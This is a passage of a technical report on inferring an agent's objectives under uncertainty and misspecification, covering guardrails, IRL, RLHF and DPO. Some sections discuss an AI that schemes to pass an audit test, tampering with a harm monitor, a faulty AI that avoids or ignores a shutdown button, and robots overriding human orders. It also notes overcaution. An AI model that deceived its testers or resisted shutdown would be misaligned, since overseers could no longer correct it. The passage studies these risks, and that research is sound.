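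An option now has a range of expected rewards, and there is more than one way to compare ranges. Troffaes (2007) discusses the main methods in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. The table applies four of them to the robot playing for a person. The set contains priors with mean coin weights from 0.3 to 0.7, so the expected reward for each goal also ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.

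| Rule | Allowed without mixing | Allowed if the even mix is available |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin: highest lower limit | Safe option | Even mix |
| Γ-maximax: highest upper limit | Coin or edge | Coin or edge |
| E-admissibility: best under at least one prior | Coin or edge | Coin, edge or mix |
| Maximality: no other option is better under every prior | Any of the three | Coin, edge or mix |

The safe option is not best under any single prior, because one of the goals always has a mean of at least 0.5. Maximality still permits it, since neither goal beats it under every prior. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents maximality as a natural generalisation of maximising expected value. However, maximality often permits several options, and a robot must still choose one.

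Γ-maximin always gives an answer but can make a decision-maker abandon its own plans. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* contrasts this with using a single prior, which cannot produce this inconsistency. For example, suppose the prior probability of the edge objective lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and an auditor is about to watch an AI play one moved-coin level. If the AI goes to the coin but its objective is the edge, the auditor will lose 10. If the AI goes to the edge, the auditor may take a bet that pays 1 if the edge is its objective and loses 2 if not.

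In advance, planning to take the bet has a lowest expected value of −0.19, compared with −0.5 for planning to refuse it. The bet pays off when the edge prior is high, which is also when the other loss is likely. But once the agent has gone to the edge, that loss is no longer possible. The posterior then ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and the bet's lowest expected value is −0.5, so the auditor refuses it.

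*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that plan with a related structure, which attaches an offset to each probability model. The offset can record what was at stake in outcomes that didn't happen, which gives the agent a way to stick to its plan.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A guardrail that blocks dangerous actions needs an upper bound on the probability of harm more than it needs to identify the best action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such bounds from a posterior over theories. A theory is any complete account of how the data arise, which could include a trained system's objective. The paper assumes that the candidate set is countable and includes the true theory with a nonzero prior.

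If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each theory predicts a different distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. The guardrail can then find the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, the probability of harm this theory predicts is at least as high as the true probability. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough. It also doesn't apply to the coin and the edge, because they predict the same distribution in ordinary levels.

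A second result drops both conditions. It relies on the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average as data come in. If it had more than a one-in-twenty chance of ever rising twentyfold, then someone could profit on average from a share with that price by buying now and selling if it got there. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. Writing p* for that prior,

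P(harm | truth) ≤ max [P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory)] / (δ × p*)

This limit is often useless. Suppose the edge objective has a prior of 0.01, running to the edge does damage, and δ is 0.05. After any number of ordinary levels, the maximum is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, from the coin objective. If the edge objective is true, the limit is 0.099 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 198.

Bengio and colleagues get a better limit by ranking the theories from most to least probable. They keep each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and the theories ranked above it, then take the highest harm that any kept theory predicts. If α is below δ × p*, where p* is the true theory's prior, the true theory is kept with probability at least 1 − δ. With α = 0.0004, the edge objective is kept and the limit is 0.9. Raising α to 0.02 excludes it and lowers the limit to 0.1, but the guarantee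 then covers only theories with a prior above 0.4. Averaging predicted harm over the posterior would give 0.108. The auditor has to decide how improbable a theory must be before the guardrail may ignore it, and no conventional threshold helps with that decision.

They tested these guardrails on a slot-machine problem with ten arms, where a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determined the rewards and too high a reward made the machine explode. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little and usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. For values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Because there were 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee would need α below 0.00005,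 where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The prior was also exactly right, which would rarely be true in practice.

The amount of risk allowed per action also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities of harm let the agent die often if it allowed actions with a 10% chance of harm. Over 25 such actions, the chance of an explosion is 93%.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a pair of observationally equivalent theories that is hard to avoid. An event counts as harm under the first theory if harm occurs, and under the second if the monitoring system records harm. The two make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the monitor, so their prior odds don't change until then. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration. If the first theory treats tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

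The paper lists overcaution as an open problem. A simple theory under which a harmless action is wrong may fit the data no matter how much there is, and the paper does not yet establish a limit on how much this could hamper the agent. One possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

### What an answer is worth

How much a robot loses by being cautious depends on how common danger is. Suppose it gains 0.3 by crossing an unfamiliar terrain that is safe and loses 10 by crossing one that is dangerous, and a share h of such terrains are dangerous. Crossing them all is better than avoiding them all only if h is below about 3%. If the robot can ask someone whether a terrain is safe, at a loss of 0.1 per question, then asking is better than crossing without asking when h is above 1%, and better than avoiding when h is below 67%. Avoiding all unfamiliar terrain therefore makes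 sense mainly when nobody is available to ask.

In the coin example, a robot that learns which goal the person prefers gets the larger of the two weights as its reward. If the coin weight is uniform between 0 and 1, this reward averages 0.75, which is 0.25 more than the robot would get by acting on the mean. The gain is 0.5 if the person wants only one of the two goals, and about 0.05 if the coin weight is known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The mean reward is the same in all three cases, so an agent that keeps only the mean can't tell whether asking a question is worthwhile.

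In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the robot ask designers to compare reward functions, and the robot selects the questions that should reveal most about the true one. This did substantially better in test environments than inverse reward design without questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning.

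The question that would most reduce a robot's uncertainty isn't always the most useful one, because some of that uncertainty may not affect what the robot should do. Regan and Boutilier use questions about whether the reward for some state and action is at least b. One of their strategies is to ask about the reward with the widest remaining range. The other gives more weight to states that the current policy, or the best policy under the most damaging reward, would visit often. In random environments with 50 unknown rewards, the second strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It left 68% of the original uncertainty unresolved, while the first strategy left only 16% but reduced regret more slowly.

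Regan and Boutilier tested a larger problem, sharing computing resources between two servers. They brought regret close to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. Questions chosen to improve the worst-case reward covered 68% of the pairs and were less effective. The simulated users always answered correctly, which real users would not.

With a trained system, developers can run a test instead of asking a question. Suppose releasing the CoinRun agent is worth 1 if it pursues the coin and −20 if it pursues the edge, and the edge objective has a probability of 0.1. Releasing it untested has an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the developers should hold it back. Suppose they instead run one level with the coin moved and release the agent only if it goes to the coin. If a coin-seeking agent passes this test with probability 0.9 and an edge-seeking agent with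 probability 0.1, the expected value is 0.81 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.61.

Suppose that half of that 0.1 belongs to a scheming agent, which would do the same damage but behaves in the test like an agent that wants coins. Releasing after a pass is then worth 0.81 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.19. The developers should hold the agent back whatever the result, so the test has no value.

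## When the true objective is not among the candidates

An observer who leaves the true objective off the list can never discover it. The posterior over the listed candidates still adds up to 1, so the observer can become very confident in one of them even though all are wrong. The observer can also become confident in a wrong candidate when the true objective is on the list but the behavioural model is wrong. Both problems are misspecification. The statistics are the same for people and trained systems, though most of the research is about inferring what people want.

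### The closest wrong candidate

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B and picks A 60% of the time. An observer is considering two candidate objectives. Under the first, the agent strongly prefers A and picks it 90% of the time. Under the second, the agent slightly prefers B and picks A 40% of the time.

Write p for the true probabilities of the two options and q₁ and q₂ for the probabilities under the candidates. Each choice changes the log odds of the second candidate against the first by log(q₂/q₁), which on average is

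Σ p(x) log [q₂(x)/q₁(x)] = D(p‖q₁) − D(p‖q₂)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

which is zero if q matches p and positive otherwise. For the two candidates,

D(p‖q₁) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.311

D(p‖q₂) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) = 0.081

The log odds therefore rise by 0.230 nats per choice. After 100 typical choices they have risen by 23 nats, so an observer who started from even odds favours the second candidate by about ten billion to one. The observer is almost certain that the agent prefers B, although it prefers A. The first candidate has the right preference but fits the choices poorly, because it implies that B is a rare mistake and the agent picks B 40% of the time. The evidence would favour the first candidate only if the agent picked A more than about 69% of the time.

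The loss from this error depends on why the agent picks A only 60% of the time. If the agent is a person with β = 2.2, A is worth 0.18 more to them than B, and a robot that always serves them B loses 0.18 each time. If the person is instead less reliable than the observer assumes, with β at about 0.4, A is worth 1 more than B. The person's behaviour would be the same, but the robot would lose 1 each time.

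Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up on the candidates closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to candidate sets that a finite list of parameters cannot describe. In both cases, whether the prior allows a candidate at all matters much more than how much probability the candidate starts with. A prior of a million to one against the second candidate would delay the posterior's shift to it by only about 60 choices.

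A short record can still point the other way by chance. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* approximates the probability that n observations favour the more distant of two wrong models by a factor of at least k:

Φ(−(√n/σ) × [log(k)/n + ΔK])

Here ΔK is the difference between the two divergences, σ is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio for one observation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example σ is about 1.27, so there is about a 4% chance that 100 choices will favour the first candidate by any amount.

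When two candidates are equally close to the truth because they predict exactly the same behaviour, the prior permanently fixes the odds between them, as it does for the coin and the edge in ordinary CoinRun levels. But equally close candidates can also predict different behaviour. Suppose the agent picks A half the time, and one candidate predicts it will pick A 40% of the time while the other predicts 60%. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of the 60% candidate by 1.5, and each choice of B divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend on which option happens to be ahead. After 10,000 choices, there is a 91% chance that the observer is more than 99% sure of one candidate or the other, although the agent is indifferent. Luck matters more than the prior in this case, because a lead of only about 11 choices can cancel prior odds of 99 to 1.

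More data can also change which candidate the posterior favours. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges. In *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, Yang and Zhu (2018) use this kind of behaviour to explain why biologists often get implausibly high probabilities for particular evolutionary trees.

*Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, a study of brain wiring, used a longer list of candidate models, removed the one that had generated its data, and ran the inference again. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models rather than spreading out. Nearly all the models it ruled out were very different from the true one, so the inference was still useful for rejecting bad candidates.

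### Omissions that leave no trace

In the 60% example, the observer could notice that something was wrong by comparing the winning candidate's predictions with the record. That candidate predicts about 40 choices of A in 100, give or take 5, and the agent made 60. The posterior doesn't show this mismatch because it only compares the candidates with each other. With enough data, checking predictions against the record can usually reveal that an omitted objective would have fitted better.

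If the omitted objective is observationally equivalent to one on the list, checking the model against the data cannot reveal the omission. The trained agent discussed earlier might be pursuing the coin, pursuing the edge or scheming, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An auditor who never thought of scheming would start with 2/3 for the coin and 1/3 for the edge. After the agent goes to a moved coin once, this auditor's posterior for the coin objective is 0.95, and further successes bring it close to 1. If scheming were on the list, that posterior could never rise much above 6/7. The agent goes to the coin 90% of the time, as the coin objective predicts, so the auditor's model passes every check.

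The ratio of coin to edge is correct in both cases. Leaving out an equivalent objective doesn't distort the odds among the others, but it inflates their probabilities. Leaving out an objective that fits better can also put the others in the wrong order, as it did with A and B.

### Which wrong behavioural models do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when an observer assumes the wrong link between a person's objective and their behaviour. Write f for the assumed behavioural model, g for the real one and R* for the person's true reward function. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward function R_h that satisfies

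f(R_h) = g(R*)

The analysis covers only errors for which there is still an objective R_h that fits the data perfectly, so the data cannot reveal the error. An error is harmless if every such R_h is equivalent to the true objective R*. This can mean that R_h and R* make the same policies optimal or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
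|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |
| Optimal | None | None |

Suppose a person takes the best of three actions 70% of the time, the worst 25% and the middle one 5%. An observer who assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often, will wrongly rank the worst action above the middle one. The observer still ranks the best action first, so the error does no harm unless that action is unavailable. But if habit makes the person take the worst action most often, the observer will mistake it for the best.

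In the 60% example, a wrong β could lead the observer to the wrong option, even though the table implies that a wrong β is harmless. This could happen because the observer had only two candidates and neither fitted. With every reward function available, the observer would have inferred a small preference for A.

None of these models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the effect of such an error with a STARC distance, which is 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically and 1 for opposite rewards. However small the error in either parameter, a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly can be about 0.5 away from the true one. Skalse and Abate call rewards this far apart nearly orthogonal, though the angle between them is 60°.

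Potential shaping explains why small errors in the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose a person can accept or decline a job that takes two steps. They accept 90% of the time, so with β = 2.2 accepting is worth 1 more than declining. The true rewards are 1 for starting and 0 for finishing. The observer assumes γ = 0.9, when the person's discount factor is really 0.92. Rewards of 91 for starting and −100 for finishing also fit perfectly, because

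91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1

But at the person's own discount factor, these rewards make the job worth 91 − 92 = −1, so the person should decline it. With rewards of 9,001 and −10,000, an error of 0.0002 in the discount factor would be enough to reverse the conclusion. Economists' estimates of people's discount rates vary far more than that. Skalse and Abate also point out that many studies find that people don't discount exponentially.

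The 2024 paper also proves that, for any continuous behavioural model, a small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose one person values A 0.001 more than B and another values B 0.001 more than A. With β = 2.2, the first picks A 50.055% of the time and the second picks it 49.945% of the time. Their rewards are opposites, but it would take over three million choices for either percentage to be two standard errors from 50%. Mixing these people up loses only 0.001 per choice, which makes the theorem less alarming. But a very unreliable person with much more at stake would behave the same way.

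These theorems describe the worst case over all rewards that fit, and a prior can make the worst case improbable. A standard Gaussian prior on each reward would give almost no probability to rewards of 91 and −100. Skalse and Abate (2023) find that, when the candidate set is restricted, the errors they prove harmless stay harmless as long as the true reward is in the set. Some harmful errors also become harmless. If only one transition has a nonzero reward, for example, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

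A similar argument applies to a known prior. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set with probability 1 − δ, and the method returns a reward from that set whenever one fits. If choosing the wrong reward within the set does no harm, the method gets an equivalent reward with probability at least 1 − δ. An observer who is right that 95% of people have sparse (mostly zero) rewards would then be correct at least 95% of the time. For the remaining 5%, the method may still find a sparse reward that fits, and the data would not reveal the error. An analyst also cannot safely exclude large rewards that nearly cancel, since a loan, for example, offers something like 91 now and −100 later.

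Experimental results are less severe than the worst case. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that more accurate models reduce these errors.

### Options the person never had

A behavioural model also needs a list of the options a person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design makes it the only one they notice, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging.

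Suppose the robot has two candidate objectives for a shopper, getting flashy packaging and getting a bargain, and one of them is the true objective. With β = 2.2, each purchase multiplies the odds of the flashy candidate by nine, so ten purchases multiply them by about 3.5 billion. If the robot knew that the shopper had noticed only one packet, the purchases would leave the odds unchanged, because both candidates give the only option a probability of 1.

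Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's and by whether the person had access to the best option on either list. They tested each class in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list. The robot started with the correct reward for reaching the goal and a uniform prior over the weights for lava and for each time step. The table shows how much reward the robot lost compared with one that had the person's real list.

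| Robot's list | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The mean in the last row comes from a few trials with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. The standard error of that mean over 24 trials is about 1.3, so the exact figure is unreliable.

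The robot's inference goes disastrously wrong when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person can choose only between two bad paths and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. Every other path on the robot's list is shorter and crosses less lava, so the robot concludes that the person likes both lava and long journeys, when in fact the person dislikes both.

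The regrets in the first two rows are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. Whatever the robot loses with one assignment of the lists, it gains when they are swapped, so its expected regret is zero. Freedman and colleagues also report that short lists made the robot overconfident and long lists made it underconfident, which is surprising because a choice from a longer list would normally be more informative.

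They suggest that designers should err on the side of a long list. If the robot's list includes all of the person's options, and the person had at least two, it will normally include something worse than what the person chose. This protection fails when the person noticed only one option, as with the peanuts. A long list can also do harm in less extreme cases. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, but the robot assumed they had considered others as well, and the regret was 0.666.

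An auditor can make the same mistake about a trained system. If a language model gives a poor answer because it lacks the information for a better one, an auditor who assumes it has that information may infer that it prefers to give poor answers.

### One reward for many annotators

Developers who train language models on people's judgements usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which treats people as noisily rational when they choose between two answers, with β = 1 and the same reward function for everyone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people violate this model because different annotators have different preferences, and because preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

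Disagreement between annotators may not be detectable from how well a reward model fits their comparisons. Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A 1 point more than answer B, the other 40% value B 10 points more than A, and everyone picks the answer they value more. On average, B is better by 3.4 points. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model that gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B predicts this exactly.

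*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues for cases where people's preferences depend on something the learner can't observe, such as who is judging. If the answer pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average chance of winning a comparison rather than by their expected utility. More pairwise comparisons would not reveal the different types of annotator. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying these types requires rankings of at least three answers.

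Circular preferences are easier to notice because no reward function can reproduce them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers split into two groups, {a, b} and {c, d}. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. In comparisons between the groups, the average log odds favour a and b, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward favours c and d. This reversal depends partly on how the average is taken. If annotators see each answer as often as the original model gives it, a and b win only 48% of these comparisons, and their average log odds are positive because b beats d so often.

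A developer can also have the right preference model but too few candidate rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method for training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implicit reward of an answer is τ × log(π/π₀), where π₀ and π are the answer's probabilities before and after training and τ again sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The candidate set therefore contains only the rewards the network can express in this form. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO picks the candidate closest to the true reward in Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by how often annotators compared each pair of answers.

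In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model's one adjustable parameter can only raise the first answer's implicit reward by x and lower the second's by x, relative to the third. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, the best fit is x = 1, because the first answer's true reward is higher by 1. This also lowers the implicit reward of the second answer, which is the best of the three. With τ = 10, the average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, x would be about −0.43 and the second answer would correctly rank first.

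Even unlimited data with no labelling mistakes would not correct the first result. Which candidate counts as closest therefore depends on where the data come from, and two developers with the same candidates and population of annotators can get opposite rankings. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a modified method that gives the reward extra freedom.

Even a perfectly inferred reward can lead to the wrong policy if the assumptions about preferences are wrong. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) supposes that people's comparisons reflect an ideal language model π*, and that they prefer answers in proportion to π* raised to some power c. The fitted reward is then c × log π*, and RLHF turns this into a policy proportional to

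π₀ × (π*)^(c/τ)

which still contains the original model π₀. In a simulation in *Beyond RLHF*, RLHF did not converge to the ideal model as the number of comparisons grew, even with τ tuned for each sample size.

### When an AI stops deferring

An AI that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to accept correction, since the person's attempt to switch it off is evidence about what they want. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the standard term "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates with corrections despite the usual incentives to resist them. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) uses a series of small games to show that uncertainty no longer makes an AI corrigible if its set of candidate objectives is wrong.

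In the first game, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. A faulty AI still updates its beliefs about θ when the person recommends an action, but it always takes the risky action because it believes that action is worth either 2 or 54. There is a 5% chance that the AI is faulty and θ = 1, in which case the person receives −50. This contributes −2.5 to their expected reward. They receive at most 2 in the other 95% of cases, so their expected reward is negative whatever they do.

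A shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and under both values of θ a faulty AI expects continuing to be worth more. Earlier theorems by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imply that an AI never lowers a person's expected reward by departing from that person's recommendations. But the theorems assume that the AI's posterior for θ is correct, which isn't true of Carey's faulty AI.

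Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problems. Suppose an AI is about to do something worth 1 if the person wants it and −1 if they don't. With β = 2.2, the person orders it to stop with probability 0.9 if the action is unwanted and 0.1 if it is wanted. If the AI's prior probability that the action is unwanted is 0.5, it stops after one order. If its prior is 0.01, one order raises the probability to only 0.08, and it stops only after three orders, while with a prior of zero it never stops.

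Even an AI whose candidates include the true objective may remain too uncertain to defer to a person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what one action can reveal. Suppose a person's action is the only best one under their true goal, but one of two equally good actions under another goal. However reliable the person is, seeing this action raises the probability of the true goal from 1/2 to only 2/3. If overriding the person would gain 3 under the other goal and lose 1 under the true one, an AI that maximises expected reward will override them.

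Programmers could instead hard-code the AI to shut down when a person presses a button. In Carey's game, the person can then ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it takes the risky one, for an expected reward of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the state where the button works, a faulty AI will avoid it. Offering the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it isn't faulty. Offering exactly the reward it expects from continuing works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it.

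Another proposal has the AI follow instructions for a trial period, then act independently only if it predicted the person's choices accurately. Carey describes an AI whose world model treats two different actions as the same. The person always takes the better action, and the AI predicts every choice correctly. After the trial, the AI takes the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the AI never shuts down. Carey prefers a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the AI's prior, reward function and list of actions are all wrong.

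## Detecting and repairing a poor candidate set

A robot can sometimes detect that its list of candidate objectives is incomplete when a person does things that make little sense under any of them. Some tests check for this misfit in data the robot already has. Other methods need a person who gives orders, a source of new candidates, or access to a trained system's internals. Most of the experiments are about what a person wants, but the statistics also apply to a trained system.

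### When no candidate explains a push

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and someone pushes it away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the cup a little closer to the table. If the robot treats every push as evidence about the features it knows, it will conclude that the person wants the cup lower. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, try to prevent this by no longer treating the reliability coefficient β as known. Ideally, the robot would infer β together with the objective's weights θ:

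P(θ, β | D) ∝ P(D | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

If some θ explains the behaviour well, the posterior favours that θ with a high β. If none does, the behaviour looks close to random under every θ, so the estimated β is low for all of them. At β = 0, every θ gives the data the same probability, so the robot keeps its prior over θ. Doubling θ has the same effect as doubling β, so values of β are comparable only if θ has a fixed length.

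Inferring β also corrects the earlier mistake about the agent that picked A 60% of the time, where the observer fixed β at 2.2 and became almost certain that the agent preferred B. The candidate that prefers A now matches the 60% rate at β ≈ 0.4, while the best fit for the candidate that prefers B is β = 0, which predicts 50%. If each candidate gets its best β, 100 typical choices favour the one that prefers A by about 7.5 to 1.

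*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate objectives combined three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The robot started with a uniform prior over 19 combinations of feature weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

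When the participants tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. Pooling all 12 still gave the right weights, but with β at about 1 instead of 100, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When the participants tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the posterior stayed spread over all 19 combinations at the lowest values of β, because distance from the body was not one of the robot's features.

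Full inference is too slow for a robot that has to react to a push as it happens. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the person's push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup, so β̂ is high. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, β̂ is low. The robot then updates its weights by

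θ_new = θ − α × p × (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

where Φ lists the feature totals along a path, α is a step size, and p is the probability that the known features explain the push. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1.

In recordings of 12 more people, β̂ was significantly higher when the person was correcting a feature on the robot's list. Another 12 people then corrected the robot while it was learning, when it either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot's regret was significantly lower with the new method when it lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but the two methods did not differ detectably when it had the feature. The new method can stop a robot from learning the wrong thing, but it can't supply a missing feature. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't find the robot any better at completing the task or understanding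 what they wanted.

β can be low even when no feature is missing. In another test, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table. The optimal path lowers the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration could leave the robot unsure even though distance from the table was on its list. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong behavioural model. This limitation matters because, as Skalse and Abate point out, the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any standard model.

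### Comparing predictions with the record

The observer can test for misfit more generally by comparing the model's predictions with the record, as they could have done in the 60% example. In a posterior predictive check, the observer draws objectives from the posterior, simulates many records from them, and looks for ways the real record differs from the simulated ones.

The result depends on which aspect of the records the observer compares. The shopper described earlier got 20 choices out of 100 wrong, always in favour of goods near the till. Once the observer has fitted β, simulated shoppers also make about 20 mistakes, so counting mistakes reveals nothing. Checking which goods the mistakes favour is more informative. If the worse item is equally likely to be near the till or far from it, the chance that 20 random mistakes all favour goods near the till is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million.

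The observer could repair the model by adding a liking for goods near the till to the objective, or by adding a tendency to misjudge prices there to the behavioural model. Either repair could reproduce the same choices and pass the check, but only the first would lead a robot to shop near the till on the person's behalf.

### Orders that no candidate makes sensible

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can follow or ignore the order a person gives it at each step. If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that acts on the posterior mean does better on average than one that always obeys. As the robot using the posterior mean learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best.

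Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions, ten features and a noisily rational simulated person (β = 0.5). The robot acted on the maximum-likelihood weights, those that made the person's past orders most probable, without using a prior. When its list included extra features, the robot still did better than one that always obeyed, and it obeyed more often than with the correct list. When features were missing, it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

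A robot's refusal to follow a person's first order can be a warning that its candidate set is poor. If the weights have a large enough upper limit, a maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make the ordered action best, because scaling up those weights brings the order's probability close to 1. So if the robot would refuse, no objective on its list makes that action best.

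In the test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and works out for each one whether it would have obeyed had that order come first. If it would have refused too often, it keeps obeying. Otherwise it begins to act on its own estimate. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were. The test relies on leaving out the prior, because a robot that uses the posterior mean may refuse a sensible first order that its prior made improbable.

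The test is best at detecting large gaps. If a robot knows only one feature, only two of the ten actions can look best to it, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least. An order that depends entirely on other features will then look sensible one time in five. But if the robot knows nine of the ten features, every action is best under some weights, because ten random points in nine dimensions are all corners of the shape they span. The robot would follow every first order and never notice the tenth feature. Surplus features also make the warning rarer, because they make more orders look sensible.

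### Letting the data count for less

An observer who doesn't trust the model can weaken the effect of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P_η(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^η × P(R)

Statisticians call this a tempered or generalised posterior, and η the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the 60% example with β fixed, 100 choices favoured the wrong candidate by about ten billion to one. With η = 0.1 the odds are only about ten to one, but another 900 choices bring them back to about ten billion to one.

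Tempering helps more when the candidate set contains a good answer that the standard posterior doesn't favour. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give a curve-fitting example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. About half the data points lie exactly at zero, and the rest scatter around a flat line. The candidates are polynomials of degree up to 50, including the flat line, which is the closest to the truth. All of them wrongly assume the same amount of noise everywhere. But after 100 points, the standard posterior favours wiggly curves that predict badly, while a tempered posterior with η of about 0.4 predicts well.

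In their main experiments, the outcome depended on four variables, and the candidates could include up to 50 or 100 variables. When the noise assumption was right, the extra variables did no harm. When it was wrong, the standard posterior recovered only after very many observations, and it took longer with 100 variables than with 50. The behavioural model is usually wrong too, so this result is a reason to be cautious about Milli and colleagues' advice to add features freely.

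The posterior is slow to settle on the closest candidate because a mixture of several poor candidates predicts the data better than any single candidate does, so Bayes' rule keeps the mixture. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and chooses the η that minimises

Σ E[−log P(xᵢ | R)]

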